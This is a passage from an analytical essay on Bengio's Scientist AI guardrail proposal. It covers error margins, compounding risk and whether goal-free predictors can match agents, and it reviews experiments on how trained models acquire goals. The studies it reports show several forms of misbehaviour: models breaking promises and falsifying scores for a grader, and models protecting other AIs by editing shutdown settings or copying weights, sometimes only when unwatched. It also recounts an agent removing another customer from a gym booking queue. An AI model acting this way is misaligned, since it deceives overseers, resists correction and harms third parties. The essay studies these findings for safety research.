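Bengio and colleagues allow for approximation error with a safety margin. If the predictor's answers are within δ of the posterior, an answer below h − δ shows that the posterior probability is below the threshold h. For rare harms, δ must be very small. If a town will accept at most a 0.1% chance of disaster and δ is 2 percentage points, even an answer of 0% can't show that the risk is acceptable. The answers are also only probably within δ. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of being off by more than δ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 answers will be off by that much, and the agent may choose an action because of that answer.

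Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee does not formally require good uncertainty estimates, which only improve the chances. The 2026 paper leaves an explicit estimator of the network's error to future engineering. Training the policy to avoid uncertain areas seems more valuable than checking its proposals afterwards, because fewer risky actions then reach the guardrail. But this training depends on the same uncertainty estimates, so it won't steer the policy away from risks that those estimates miss.

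Some actions are harmful even though their results are easy to predict. *AI Safety* describes how an Australian man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking service did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. A good predictor could have been quite sure of the result, so only a safety goal that covered other customers would have blocked the action.

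*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested agents that received forecasts of what their actions would do, and found that relying more heavily on the forecasts did not steadily improve safety. Using them to restrict an agent's choices could give useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and the restrictions could leave more tasks unfinished and require much more computing power. The experiments used existing models rather than a predictor trained to Bengio's requirements, so they test the pairing of an agent with a forecaster but not his training method. They suggest that adding a forecaster will not keep an agent safe unless its forecasts are good in the situations the agent encounters.

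### One network in both roles

A guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, and using one network for both is a direct way to meet this requirement.

The disadvantage of using one network as both policy and guardrail is that the two roles can share mistakes. If a policy proposes a dangerous action by mistake 1% of the time, and a separate guardrail with unrelated errors misses 1% of those, a dangerous action gets through once in 10,000 proposals. If one network does both jobs, the misunderstanding that made the action look attractive may also make it look safe. In the worst case, a dangerous action gets through 1% of the time, as if there were no guardrail.

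In the interview, Wiblin said that Anthropic seemed to be using its Mythos model to monitor itself, and that even a less intelligent Scientist AI would at least be an independent judge. Bengio agreed. An agentic Scientist AI would lose some of that independence, because the same network would both propose actions and judge them. Bengio could reply that the main problem with self-monitoring is that the monitor may be dishonest, and that an honest predictor has no motive to excuse its own proposals. That is a good answer if training makes the predictor honest, but honesty does not help when the network lacks knowledge of a hazard. Lu and Bengio recommend supplementing the predictor with "heterogeneous and partially independent controls", which seems even more important when one network does both jobs.

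Joint training also has to protect the harm estimates from the policy's training. If the developer rewards the policy for proposing actions that the network rates as likely to achieve both goals, the network could raise its reward by finding better actions or by lowering its estimates of harm. The developer can block the training signal at the harm estimates, so that the policy learns from them without pushing them down. But the two roles share weights, so changes that improve the policy can still shift the harm estimates by accident. A proof for the agent would have to limit that shift, especially for the actions that the policy is learning to prefer. The proof would also have to revise the consequence-invariance rule or show that the policy's training satisfies it, because the rule covers predicted effects as well as real ones.

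### Small risks over a long course of action

A long run of actions that each pass the guardrail can also add up to serious harm, as the 50 answers in the greedy loop did. Suppose the chance of a disaster is one in a million if the agent does nothing, and each action adds 0.01 to the log-odds of disaster. The first action raises the chance to about 1.01 in a million, far too small an increase to trigger a guardrail that blocks log-odds increases of 1 or more. After 1,000 such actions, the log-odds have risen by 10, which makes the odds about 22,000 times as high and the chance of disaster about 2%. After 2,000 actions, the chance is 99.8%.

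The risk grows this fast only if it compounds. If each action instead added a separate one-in-100-million chance, 1,000 actions would raise the total from one in a million to only about 11 in a million. Separate hazards, such as a small chance of a crash on each delivery, add up more slowly in this way. Risks are more likely to compound when each action makes later ones more dangerous, for instance by giving the agent slightly more access or making people slightly more dependent on it. A guardrail that checks one action at a time may miss this buildup, because it takes the results of earlier actions as its starting point.

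Lowering the limit for each action does not always solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it while the rest of the deployment continues as before. Suppose an agent applies the same rule to a reservoir with two outlets and plans to open both, though opening either would flood a village. When the guardrail checks the north outlet, both sides of the comparison include a flood from the south outlet, so opening the north one adds no harm. When it checks the south outlet, the north one is already open, so opening the south one adds no harm either. The guardrail would allow both actions and the village would flood, even if the limit were close to zero.

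### What a limit on the whole course would have to establish

Bengio and colleagues say that a real deployment needs a proven relation between the risk of each step and the risk of the whole course. One way to get such a relation is to compare each action with stopping for good. Let L_k be the log-odds of harm if the agent takes its first k actions and then stops. Over N actions, the total increase is

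L_N − L_0 = (L_1 − L_0) + (L_2 − L_1) + … + (L_N − L_{N−1}).

If the guardrail allows each action to add at most α, a course of N actions adds at most Nα. To keep the total to at most 1 over 1,000 actions, α could be no more than 0.001. A one-in-a-million risk could then rise to at most about 2.7 in a million. This rule would also have blocked the first outlet, because stopping permanently would have kept the village dry.

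The limit assumes the harm estimates are accurate. If their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.01, they partly cancel over 1,000 actions, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the guardrail instead underestimates the harm of every action by 0.01, the unseen increase is 10, which is enough to produce the 2% risk. An agent that selects actions partly because they look safe tends to choose ones whose harm is underestimated. A proof would therefore have to bound the error on the actions the agent chooses, which can be much larger than the average error over all the actions it considers.

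Stopping also has to be safe at every point. A plan that empties the upper reservoir before a storm raises the river for an hour, so halting it halfway could be worse than finishing it or never starting. A guardrail that compared each step with stopping for good might block this sensible plan at its first step, or let the agent begin and then stop it at the worst moment. Bengio and colleagues say an agent needs a conservative default action or policy to fall back on, such as handing the gate to a trained crew. Someone would have to show that this fallback is available and safe in each situation the agent might reach.

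Finally, the limit must specify the period and the set of systems it covers. Bengio and colleagues mention a set allowance for each step, a running budget and a budget that resets after each episode, but leave the choice among the more flexible schemes to future work. A running budget that never resets will eventually stop an agent that keeps taking small risks. A budget of 0.5 that resets every day would allow an increase of 10 in 20 days if the effects last. One hundred copies of the agent with a budget of 0.1 each would allow the same increase if they all add to the same risk. The present guarantee covers only one predictor, and Bengio and colleagues have not yet established whether it holds when several interact.

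## The arguments over whether a system without goals can be as capable as an agent

A guarded agent with a risk budget will sometimes stop where an unguarded one would continue. Developers might accept that loss if it were the design's only disadvantage, but critics of oracles have long argued that a system without goals will be less capable than an agent for more fundamental reasons.

The claim that a system without goals can be as capable as an agent can mean three things, and people who argue about it often switch between them. Suppose a town wants to know why its cellars flood. An oracle alone can only weigh the records the town already has. An engineer with an oracle can read its answer, lift a manhole cover and ask again. In a scaffolded predictor, ordinary code does some of the engineer's work by ordering a camera survey and adding the results to the next query. Each is being compared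 with an agent that learned from rewards on thousands of drainage jobs and chooses its own inspections. The agent might easily beat the oracle alone, beat the engineer with an oracle only on speed, and do no better than the scaffolded predictor.

### The cost of waiting for a human

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen makes an economic claim and a claim about intelligence. The economic claim is that people want results rather than information. A driver would rather be at the destination than have excellent directions to it. An agent can deliver the result without waiting for anyone's approval, and not having to wait becomes more valuable as AI gets faster.

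Branwen's argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some of the steps get faster. If a human accounts for a fraction h of the original time, and the AI does its part s times faster than before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

The speedup from improving the AI can never exceed 1/h, where h is the human's share of the original time. If a supervisor causes half the delay in a share-trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program will make trading more than twice as fast. Suppose instead that a one-hour job consists of 54 minutes of AI work and 6 minutes of human checking. At first, dropping the check saves 10% of the time. Once the AI is 100 times faster, its part takes about half a minute, and dropping the check makes the whole job about 12 times as fast.

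The human can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. According to Branwen, players first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders, and later they picked among its suggestions. From around 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

This is good evidence against keeping a human in the loop when the goal is fixed and the machine is better at every part of the job. It is not evidence against predictors, because a program that only grades chess moves can play without a human once it has a simple wrapper. So the economic claim counts against pairing a human with an oracle, but it is only a weak objection to a scaffolded predictor.

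This argument also has less force where experiments are slow. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If a laboratory test takes three weeks and a scientist spends a day choosing it, removing the scientist speeds up the work by about 5%. Zitnik envisages scientists still choosing the experiments while AI reviews the hypotheses against each new result. This arrangement would be harder to sustain if a laboratory ran thousands of tests at once, because the scientists' attention would then limit the pace of the work.

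### Choosing what to compute and what to learn

Branwen also claims that agents will be better even at answering questions. The methods that teach a system to act can also teach it which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to learn from, how to design its own network and what new data to collect.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the amount needed. Suppose an engineer wants to find the pressure at which a type of seal fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing at random pressures would take on the order of 1,000 seals. If the engineer tests the middle of the remaining range each time, every test halves the range, and ten tests are enough. Branwen cites a theoretical result of the same form for a toy problem, where the number of examples needed to reach an error rate ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

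Fixed records can also lack data that a learner needs. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work contain little about what happens after one. Random data can be even less useful, because a robot arm that moved at random would almost never grip anything. A learner that tries its best guess and then varies it can make progress where neither kind of record would help. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games and then played against itself. Branwen credits self-play with raising AlphaGo from professional to superhuman level, partly because the program could explore positions that did not appear in its data from human games.

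Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can choose to do nothing but answer questions, which makes it a tool. This is true of the best possible systems, but training under a real budget may not find them. Branwen adds the condition that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting does not help. The essay also concedes that agent methods are harder to build and can need much more computing power, and it calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. The proof is therefore about eventual capability, and a tool could be ahead for a long time first. It also doesn't show that an agent able to answer honestly would do so.

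Much of Branwen's list does not need agency in the sense of choosing actions for their effects on the world. One item is attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input. Attention is central to the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI could use transformers or whatever else works best. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues were willing to let reinforcement learning tune the settings of a training run, because it would act only on things inside the computer. Consequence-invariant training allows such choices if they are judged by how well the predictor fits a fixed dataset. It excludes the outermost layer of Branwen's list, where a system acts on the world and training strengthens whatever produced the result the system was pursuing.

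### How much intelligence comes from prediction

In 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Branwen's argument without disputing its economic half. He accepts that people will build useful agents and that humans need not always be involved in what those agents do. But he thinks most of an agent's intelligence will come from a large model that learned to predict static data.

His reason is that intelligence grows with the computing power, data and model size used in training, and no other method can use nearly as much of them. He gives the example of a training run with 3.6 trillion steps. If the model had to act and then wait one second for the result at each step, a single copy would need about 114,000 years. He compares the predictor to a forklift, and puts its share of the computing at 99.9% in a chatbot such as GPT-3.5, one of the models behind the early ChatGPT, with a light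 adapter on top to make it useful.

The argument is convincing when results come from the physical world. It is weaker when a program can supply them, as with games, proofs and code, because a million copies practising in parallel would finish those 3.6 trillion steps in six weeks. A small share of the computing can also make a large difference to what a system can do.

The 99.9% figure also describes the models of 2023. By September 2026, Bengio was listing three kinds of reinforcement learning that follow pretraining: one for reasoning through problems with checkable answers, one for acting with tools, and one for behaving in ways that human raters approve of. He still says that models see the most data and get their encyclopedic knowledge in pretraining. Only measurements can show whether the later stages just draw out abilities that the predictor already has or create new ones. In the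 first case, Barak's picture still holds. In the second, an oracle without those new abilities would lack some intelligence as well as agency.

Static data is partly a product of agency, because it records the experiments and mistakes of people who were pursuing goals. A predictor can learn from these records without pursuing goals itself. But for questions that nobody has investigated, somebody has to collect new data.

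### Choosing experiments by expected information

When Wiblin raised this worry in the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio divided it into two problems. The first is making the best predictions from the available information. The second is working out which experiments would add the most information, and he said a good probabilistic predictor can help with this too.

The usual measure is information gain, or the expected fall in uncertainty about which theory is true. When one of two theories has probability p and the other has 1 − p, the uncertainty in bits is

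H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose the town thinks it equally likely that the water in its cellars is seeping in from the river or coming from a cracked sewer. The uncertainty is H(0.5), or 1 bit. Putting dye in the river points to the right source 90% of the time. Whatever the result, one theory then has a probability of 90% and the uncertainty is H(0.9), or 0.47 bits, so the test yields 0.53 bits. Asking a resident where the water came from points to the right source 60% of the time, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty and yields only 0.03. The town should start with the dye. Even if residents judged independently, the town would have to ask about 40 of them and go with the majority to be right 90% of the time.

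The value of a test depends on what the town already believes. If the town were already 90% sure of the sewer theory, the same dye test would yield 0.21 bits, because it would usually confirm what everyone thought. A test is informative only if the theories predict different odds for its results. The toss of a fair coin is unpredictable, but it yields no information about which theory is true because both predict the same odds.

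In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, people run the tests that the experiment generator suggests and add the results to the dataset for the next round. No part of this requires the predictor to learn from rewards. In the seal example, the cycle would also save as many tests as Branwen's agent does. If every pressure is equally likely to be the breaking point, a test at the middle of the range yields 1 bit of information, the most that a pass-or-fail test can yield. Telling 1,000 possibilities apart takes about 10 bits, so it takes ten tests. A predictor could recommend the pressure for each test to an engineer, who would run it.

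The method has weaknesses that an agent might or might not share. If the water is coming from a spring under the cellar, and the predictor gives that theory no weight, the tests that best distinguish river from sewer may miss the spring. Scoring one test at a time can also overlook tests that are useful only in combination. For example, comparing a barrel's weight before and after a storm can show whether it leaks, but neither measurement is enough alone.

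### Whether seeking information is a form of agency

A system that picks and runs experiments to reduce uncertainty is an agent whose goal is to gain information. Bengio accepted this in the 80,000 Hours interview. He described acquiring information as the user's goal and not harming people as the safety goal, and said that such a design enters "the realm of agentic systems".

A month earlier, Fornasiere and colleagues, including Bengio, had written that Scientist AI has no drive to run such experiments and "no channel through which a user could instill one". An experiment generator that people can point at a question looks much like such a channel. The two accounts are consistent only if the earlier one describes the predictor and the interview describes a larger system built around it. In that case, the system that "rests" in its uncertainty is safer but less capable than the one that designs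 experiments, and it would be a mistake to credit a single design with both the safety and the capability.

How much agency a system has depends on who makes the choices. When an engineer lists ten tests and the predictor scores them, the engineer is the agent. A generator that has learned to propose high-scoring tests is itself somewhat goal-directed. If code then runs the highest-scoring test and goes straight on to the next, no person makes any of the decisions.

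Pursuing information, like pursuing accuracy, can lead to instrumental goals such as getting more computing power. Bengio and colleagues also warned in 2025 that a system might tamper with the sources of its information gain. For example, if its score were the measured fall in uncertainty, it could rig a gauge so that every reading seemed to settle the question. The researchers propose excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and treating the AI's own computations as outside the world it reasons about. They rely on the guardrail for experiments that are informative but dangerous in themselves, such as opening the floodgate in a storm to see which streets fill first.

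A narrow version of the method carries little of this risk. If a town asks the system which of ten tests would best explain its wet cellars, and an engineer then carries out that test, the town is using about as much machine agency as a driver with a route planner. But an agent can run experiments continuously, and a scaffold that tries to match it will have to do the same.

### Searches and tools in the scaffold

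In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address the objection that competitive systems must gather information, ask questions and adapt as they go. They assign these tasks to the scaffold and set a standard for judging whether a search or tool has helped.

Suppose a user asks whether a footbridge will hold 200 people. The scaffold can look up the drawings, run a structural simulation and give the predictor the results as context. This tool use is judged by whether it improves the estimate, regardless of whether the bridge holds or the user likes the answer. Any new document must first be contextualized, so a statement on a web page that the bridge is safe enters as somebody's claim. A learned component may choose which tools to use, but it must be judged by how well it lowers the predictor's own training loss. Because the training data includes records of past tool use,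 the predictor can also learn to anticipate what a tool will return.

"A better estimate" is a clear enough standard for the simulation, which brings the predictor closer to the answer its existing information implies. It is less clear for a new measurement of the bridge, which changes the answer that the information supports. The scaffold would need something like information gain to decide whether to take the measurement. Nobody can compute the exact posterior in either case, so a developer would have to score the tool-choosing component by a substitute, such as how consistent the estimates are. The component might then learn to favour tools that make the estimates agree, whether or not they are right.

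Agents are good at more than looking things up. Wiblin pointed out that, a year or two before the interview, models with a great deal of knowledge still struggled to navigate web pages until they were given a lot of extra training. Bengio answered that the predictor could learn from records of what any agent did, what it observed and what followed, or from observations of events in which no agent took part. The predictor could then estimate which click was most likely to achieve a goal. He compared this to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of its environment from all its past experience and uses it to choose actions.

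A drawback of other agents' records is that they show those agents' mistakes and not the scaffold's own. Suppose each click the scaffold chooses has a 1% chance of leading to a kind of page absent from the records. Over a task of 100 clicks, it has a 63% chance of reaching at least one such page, where the predictor's predictions may be poor. An agent that practises on the task encounters the consequences of its own mistakes during training.

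Bengio's answer is to retrain or fine-tune the predictor on the new observations, using whatever continual learning methods other researchers find. But the safety argument excludes on-policy training, in which the predictor learns from the downstream results of its own current choices. If a scaffold clicked the wrong button, a new predictor can learn from the log that the button leads to an error page, but training rewards it only for predicting the error, not for avoiding it.

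A similar method might reproduce part of AlphaGo's self-play. A program could play games, record the winners as facts, train a new predictor to forecast who wins from a given position, and use its forecasts to choose moves in the next batch of games. With enough repetition, this starts to resemble the on-policy training that the safety argument excludes, because each predictor learns from games guided by the previous one's forecasts. The appendix does not specify how many rounds are acceptable, and it leaves the design of agents with tools to later work. An agent's lead over a scaffolded predictor may depend on how quickly this loop can run without breaking the safety argument's rules.

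The code around the predictor, called a scaffold, can also limit what the system can do. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) reports that heavy scaffolds can improve performance while reducing autonomy, which is roughly what Bengio wants. But *ReCreate* (2026) found that five hand-built scaffolds around one model together solved 184 of 300 programming problems, while the best one solved only 147, so even the best scaffold left some of the model's ability unused.

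### The case that honest models could be more capable

Bengio told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he would expect Scientist AI to be better than a standard model given the same data and computing power, mainly because it would reason better.

Current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Training rewards the chain if it leads to the right answer, so a rewarded chain can contain nonsense. Scientist AI would instead have to give every statement in its Explainer's list a probability consistent with the rest, which Bengio compares to breaking a mathematical proof into steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are right. A system that keeps track of this is less likely to be overconfident in its conclusion.

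Bengio also expects such a system to perform better when conditions change. Suppose a lock-keeper lights a lamp whenever a storm is coming. A model could learn that the river rises after the lamp is lit, and it would predict well until the town installed an automatic lamp that came on every night. A model that had learned that rain raises the river would be unaffected. He points to evidence that models that use causal structure generalise better to unfamiliar conditions, and his training method is meant to favour causal explanations.

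These are reasonable grounds for expecting better predictions, particularly on questions unlike those in the training data, but most of them do not depend on the absence of goals. A company could train an agent to break its arguments into checkable steps, or to model causes, and still use reinforcement learning. Bengio also agreed with Wiblin that current models probably represent the truth internally, because it is so useful for prediction, and then distort it in their answers. If so, part of Scientist AI's advantage is that it reports more accurately what it has worked out, rather than that it can work out more. That is a large gain for a user who has to trust the answer, but it might not make the system any better at finding a bug or designing a drug.

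Bengio objects to reinforcement learning mostly because of safety. He once showed a room of reinforcement learning researchers a slide that said only "Reinforcement learning is evil". On capability, he told Wiblin that his method is closer to pretraining, which "works really well", and that reinforcement learning is harder to do. This supports Barak's view of where knowledge comes from, but it doesn't establish that a developer can skip reinforcement learning without losing capability.

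### Cost, and why companies have not switched

Bengio does not expect training a Scientist AI to cost significantly more, because the raw data, the network architecture and the algorithm that adjusts the weights would stay the same. Only the objective and the presentation of the data would change, and advances in memory or continual learning would carry over. Using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for another developer's equally capable agent would roughly double the computing bill, since a company would have to train two models. Bengio suggested elsewhere in the interview that a guardrail might need less computing because it specialises in predicting harm, but that is hard to reconcile with the requirement that it be at least as capable as the agent it guards.

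Even if Scientist AI and an agent take similar amounts of computation to train, they may take different amounts to run. In the procedure that LawZero describes, each reply requires three queries, one to produce the reply and two for the guardrail's estimates of harm. If the system averaged over ten sets of explanations for each query, it would need 30 evaluations per reply. This may not put Scientist AI at a disadvantage, because agents also use a great deal of computation on long chains of thought.

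LawZero cannot afford to train a full-scale model from scratch. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and expected to reach the hundreds of millions with help from governments. He thinks that is enough for a proof of concept, but that full-scale training would take billions. Fine-tuning an existing model is much cheaper but gives up the mathematical guarantee.

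Wiblin was sceptical that honest models might be more capable. If they were, he said, the companies would be putting more money and people into the approach. Low investment would be better evidence against a claim about capability than against one about safety. Companies might neglect safety because others bear much of the risk, but they have strong reasons to want a more capable model.

Bengio replied that the companies did not really understand what he was doing, which was partly his own fault, because he had not yet published the mathematics. He also said that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their existing method, so they have the money to try another but not the attention. LawZero has since released the mathematics, so the first explanation no longer applies. The second still does, but it would explain the companies' behaviour equally well if his method did not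 work.

Their inaction is therefore only weak evidence that the method is inferior. Suppose that busy companies would ignore a superior but unproven method 80% of the time, and an inferior one 95% of the time. Someone who initially gave the method a 50% chance of being superior should lower that to 46% after learning that the companies ignored it. Ignoring a working system would be much stronger evidence, but Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

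Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might have more reason to gamble on a different method, since it could leap ahead if the method worked. Bengio found this plausible but would prefer that a coalition of governments take the gamble. He also expects the first customers to come from fields such as banking and the military, where an unreliable agent can do the most damage and buyers might accept a somewhat less capable system if they could trust it.

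## Experiments on where goals in trained models come from

A bank that chose a less capable system because it was more trustworthy would want experimental evidence as well as a theorem. Bengio and colleagues expect that a predictor trained neither to imitate people nor to earn rewards would be very unlikely to develop goals. There is now a fair amount of evidence that imitation and reward can each give a model unwanted goals. But this evidence does not show that removing both would prevent goals, because something else in training could also produce them.

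### Goals from reward alone

Reward can produce an unintended goal in a system that has never processed any human writing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one was the intended goal.

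Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of failure with over 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how agents generalise. An agent's goal therefore depends partly on what the network picks up easily, not only on what the developer rewards. Similarly, a predictor's fixed dataset does not determine how the network will answer questions unlike any in the data.

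An agent like this needs no concept of reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, where a model does something unintended that scores well, from reward-seeking, where it reasons about what would score well and acts on that. A well-known game-playing boat that spun in circles to collect points was only reward-hacking. A model that declines to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, but it behaves just as its developers intended, so they cannot detect the problem by watching its behaviour in training.

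### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found a way to tell a reward-seeking model from one that does what its developers want (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as blog posts, memos and academic papers, in which the grader (the program that scores a model in training) prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences swapped. The more the two copies follow what their documents say the grader prefers, the more reward-seeking the model is.

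The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Most of the preferences were about trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where a model otherwise has little reason to choose one over the other. The researchers put the preferences into training documents because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

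The experiment needed two opposed authorities because models infer one authority's preferences from the other's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership endorsed EU law, and so adopted the style.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but the check was still least successful on conflicts between the grader and users, which matter a great deal in practice.

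They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average pull toward the grader grew over the run, whichever authority opposed the grader. Behaviour changed comparatively little in contests between the other authorities. If the later versions had just been better at absorbing documents, behaviour should have changed in those contests too.

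The clearest result concerns honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then cannot complete its task without it. The documents said either that the grader wanted the task completed and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader wants completion | Grader wants honesty | Difference in log-odds |
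|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tried the method on two models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style preference, this training raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

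These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, though the o3 versions all came from one training run, and the increase was weaker and less consistent on two of the four main sets of tasks. The bigger limitation for Scientist AI is that the comparison starts after reinforcement learning has begun, so it doesn't show whether a model with no reinforcement learning would seek reward.

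The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) attempted the missing comparison with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have been too light or too narrow to produce the effect, so it does not undermine the o3 result. But it suggests that reinforcement learning does not automatically make a model reward-seeking. That is compatible with Bengio's argument, since he objects to the risk of such goals, even if they don't always appear.

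### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, tries to explain when such traits spread. The framework, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and is tested on real training runs. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, a post about a toy mathematical model, reaches a similar conclusion. In that model, reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

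A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose reasoning about the grader starts out a million times rarer than the ordinary habit for each kind of task, and every update multiplies the weight of a strategy that worked by 1.2. If a developer divides 100 updates evenly between two kinds of task, each habit gets 50, while reasoning about the grader works on both kinds and gets all 100. It gains on each habit by a factor of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,000, and remains rare. If the developer divides the updates evenly among ten kinds of task, each habit gets only ten. Reasoning about the grader then gains by a factor of 1.2⁹⁰, or about 13 million, and ends up about 13 times as common as any one habit.

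Consequence-invariant training offers no reward for pleasing a grader, so it would not favour this strategy. But it will still strengthen internal processes that lower the loss on many kinds of question more than processes that help with only one, and Scientist AI's training data would be extremely varied. This adds to the worry that training might favour a general skill of searching and so raise C_bad, the safety theorem's factor for how much training concentrates dangerous predictors. One way to investigate this would be to measure which traits spread during a predictor's training, as van der Weij and colleagues do for reinforcement learning.

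### Goals copied from text

Researchers can study imitation by testing models that haven't been trained with reinforcement learning. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), using models with up to 52 billion parameters. Larger models more often repeated a user's opinions back to the user, and this was about as common without reinforcement learning as with it. Larger models also gave more answers that stated a desire to acquire resources and keep their goals. But reinforcement learning from human feedback increased the stated desire to avoid being shut down, so neither imitation nor reinforcement learning alone accounts for all the results.

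In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) tested what in the training text produces such answers, which comparing models of different sizes does not show. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the text described AIs behaving badly or well. Extra documents about misbehaving AIs made the models' answers more misaligned, while extra documents about well-behaved AIs cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

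This strongly supports the claim about imitation, because changing the text changed the behaviour. But both studies mostly measured what models say they would do. A text predictor that writes "I would copy myself to another server" may be describing how AIs behave in stories, without selecting its words to bring about any effect. This distinction matters less once a developer gives the model tools, because a program that carries out the model's words will copy the files either way.

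### Protecting other AIs from shutdown

Bengio's own example of a goal learned through imitation involves models that act. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz put models in situations where following an instruction would cause another AI to be shut down. Toback's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) describes one scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. In others, according to Fortune (2026), a model had to grade a second AI that would be shut down if it scored too low.

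Every model tested protected other models at least some of the time without being prompted to, including GPT-5.2, two Gemini 3 models, two Claude models and three Chinese ones. Some inflated the other AI's score, some edited the settings that controlled its shutdown, and some copied its weights to another machine. In some cases, a model falsified scores only when it did not expect people to be watching.

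Bengio told 80,000 Hours that reward was a poor explanation for why a model would protect another AI, because it is unclear how doing so would help the model achieve anything. He attributed the behaviour largely to pretraining, since protecting others like oneself is very human. He weakened this argument somewhat in September 2026, when he wrote that collaboration follows rationally from reward-seeking whenever several agents have overlapping goals. A model might then protect another AI because that AI could be useful to it.

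The security company NeuralTrust suggests another possibility, that safety training has generalised too far. Developers reward models for refusing to cause harm, and a model might treat deleting an AI as a kind of harm. According to a second Fortune (2026) article, the researchers mention patterns in human data and a general aversion to harming other agents as possible explanations.

The scenarios may also have resembled fiction. OpenBrain is the name of the company in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which an AI turns against its developer. A model trained on that text might be continuing its plot, which would still be imitation, but of stories about AI rather than of human loyalty.

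The study cannot show which of these explanations is correct, because all the named models had been through both pretraining and reinforcement learning. A researcher could separate them by running the same scenarios on versions of one model saved after each training stage. The behaviour should be rare before safety training if that training is the cause, but already present after pretraining if the cause is imitation. To run the scenarios on the pretrained version, the researcher would have to teach it to use the tools without also teaching it how to treat other AIs.

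Under either explanation, the cause would be something LawZero plans to leave out of the predictor's training. The results are therefore consistent with Bengio's premise, but they would look much the same if goals also had a third source.

### Harmful behaviour from a fixed dataset

Emergent misalignment is a harder case for Scientist AI, because it can arise from training that doesn't reward consequences. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The examples contained no statements about AI or human values. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

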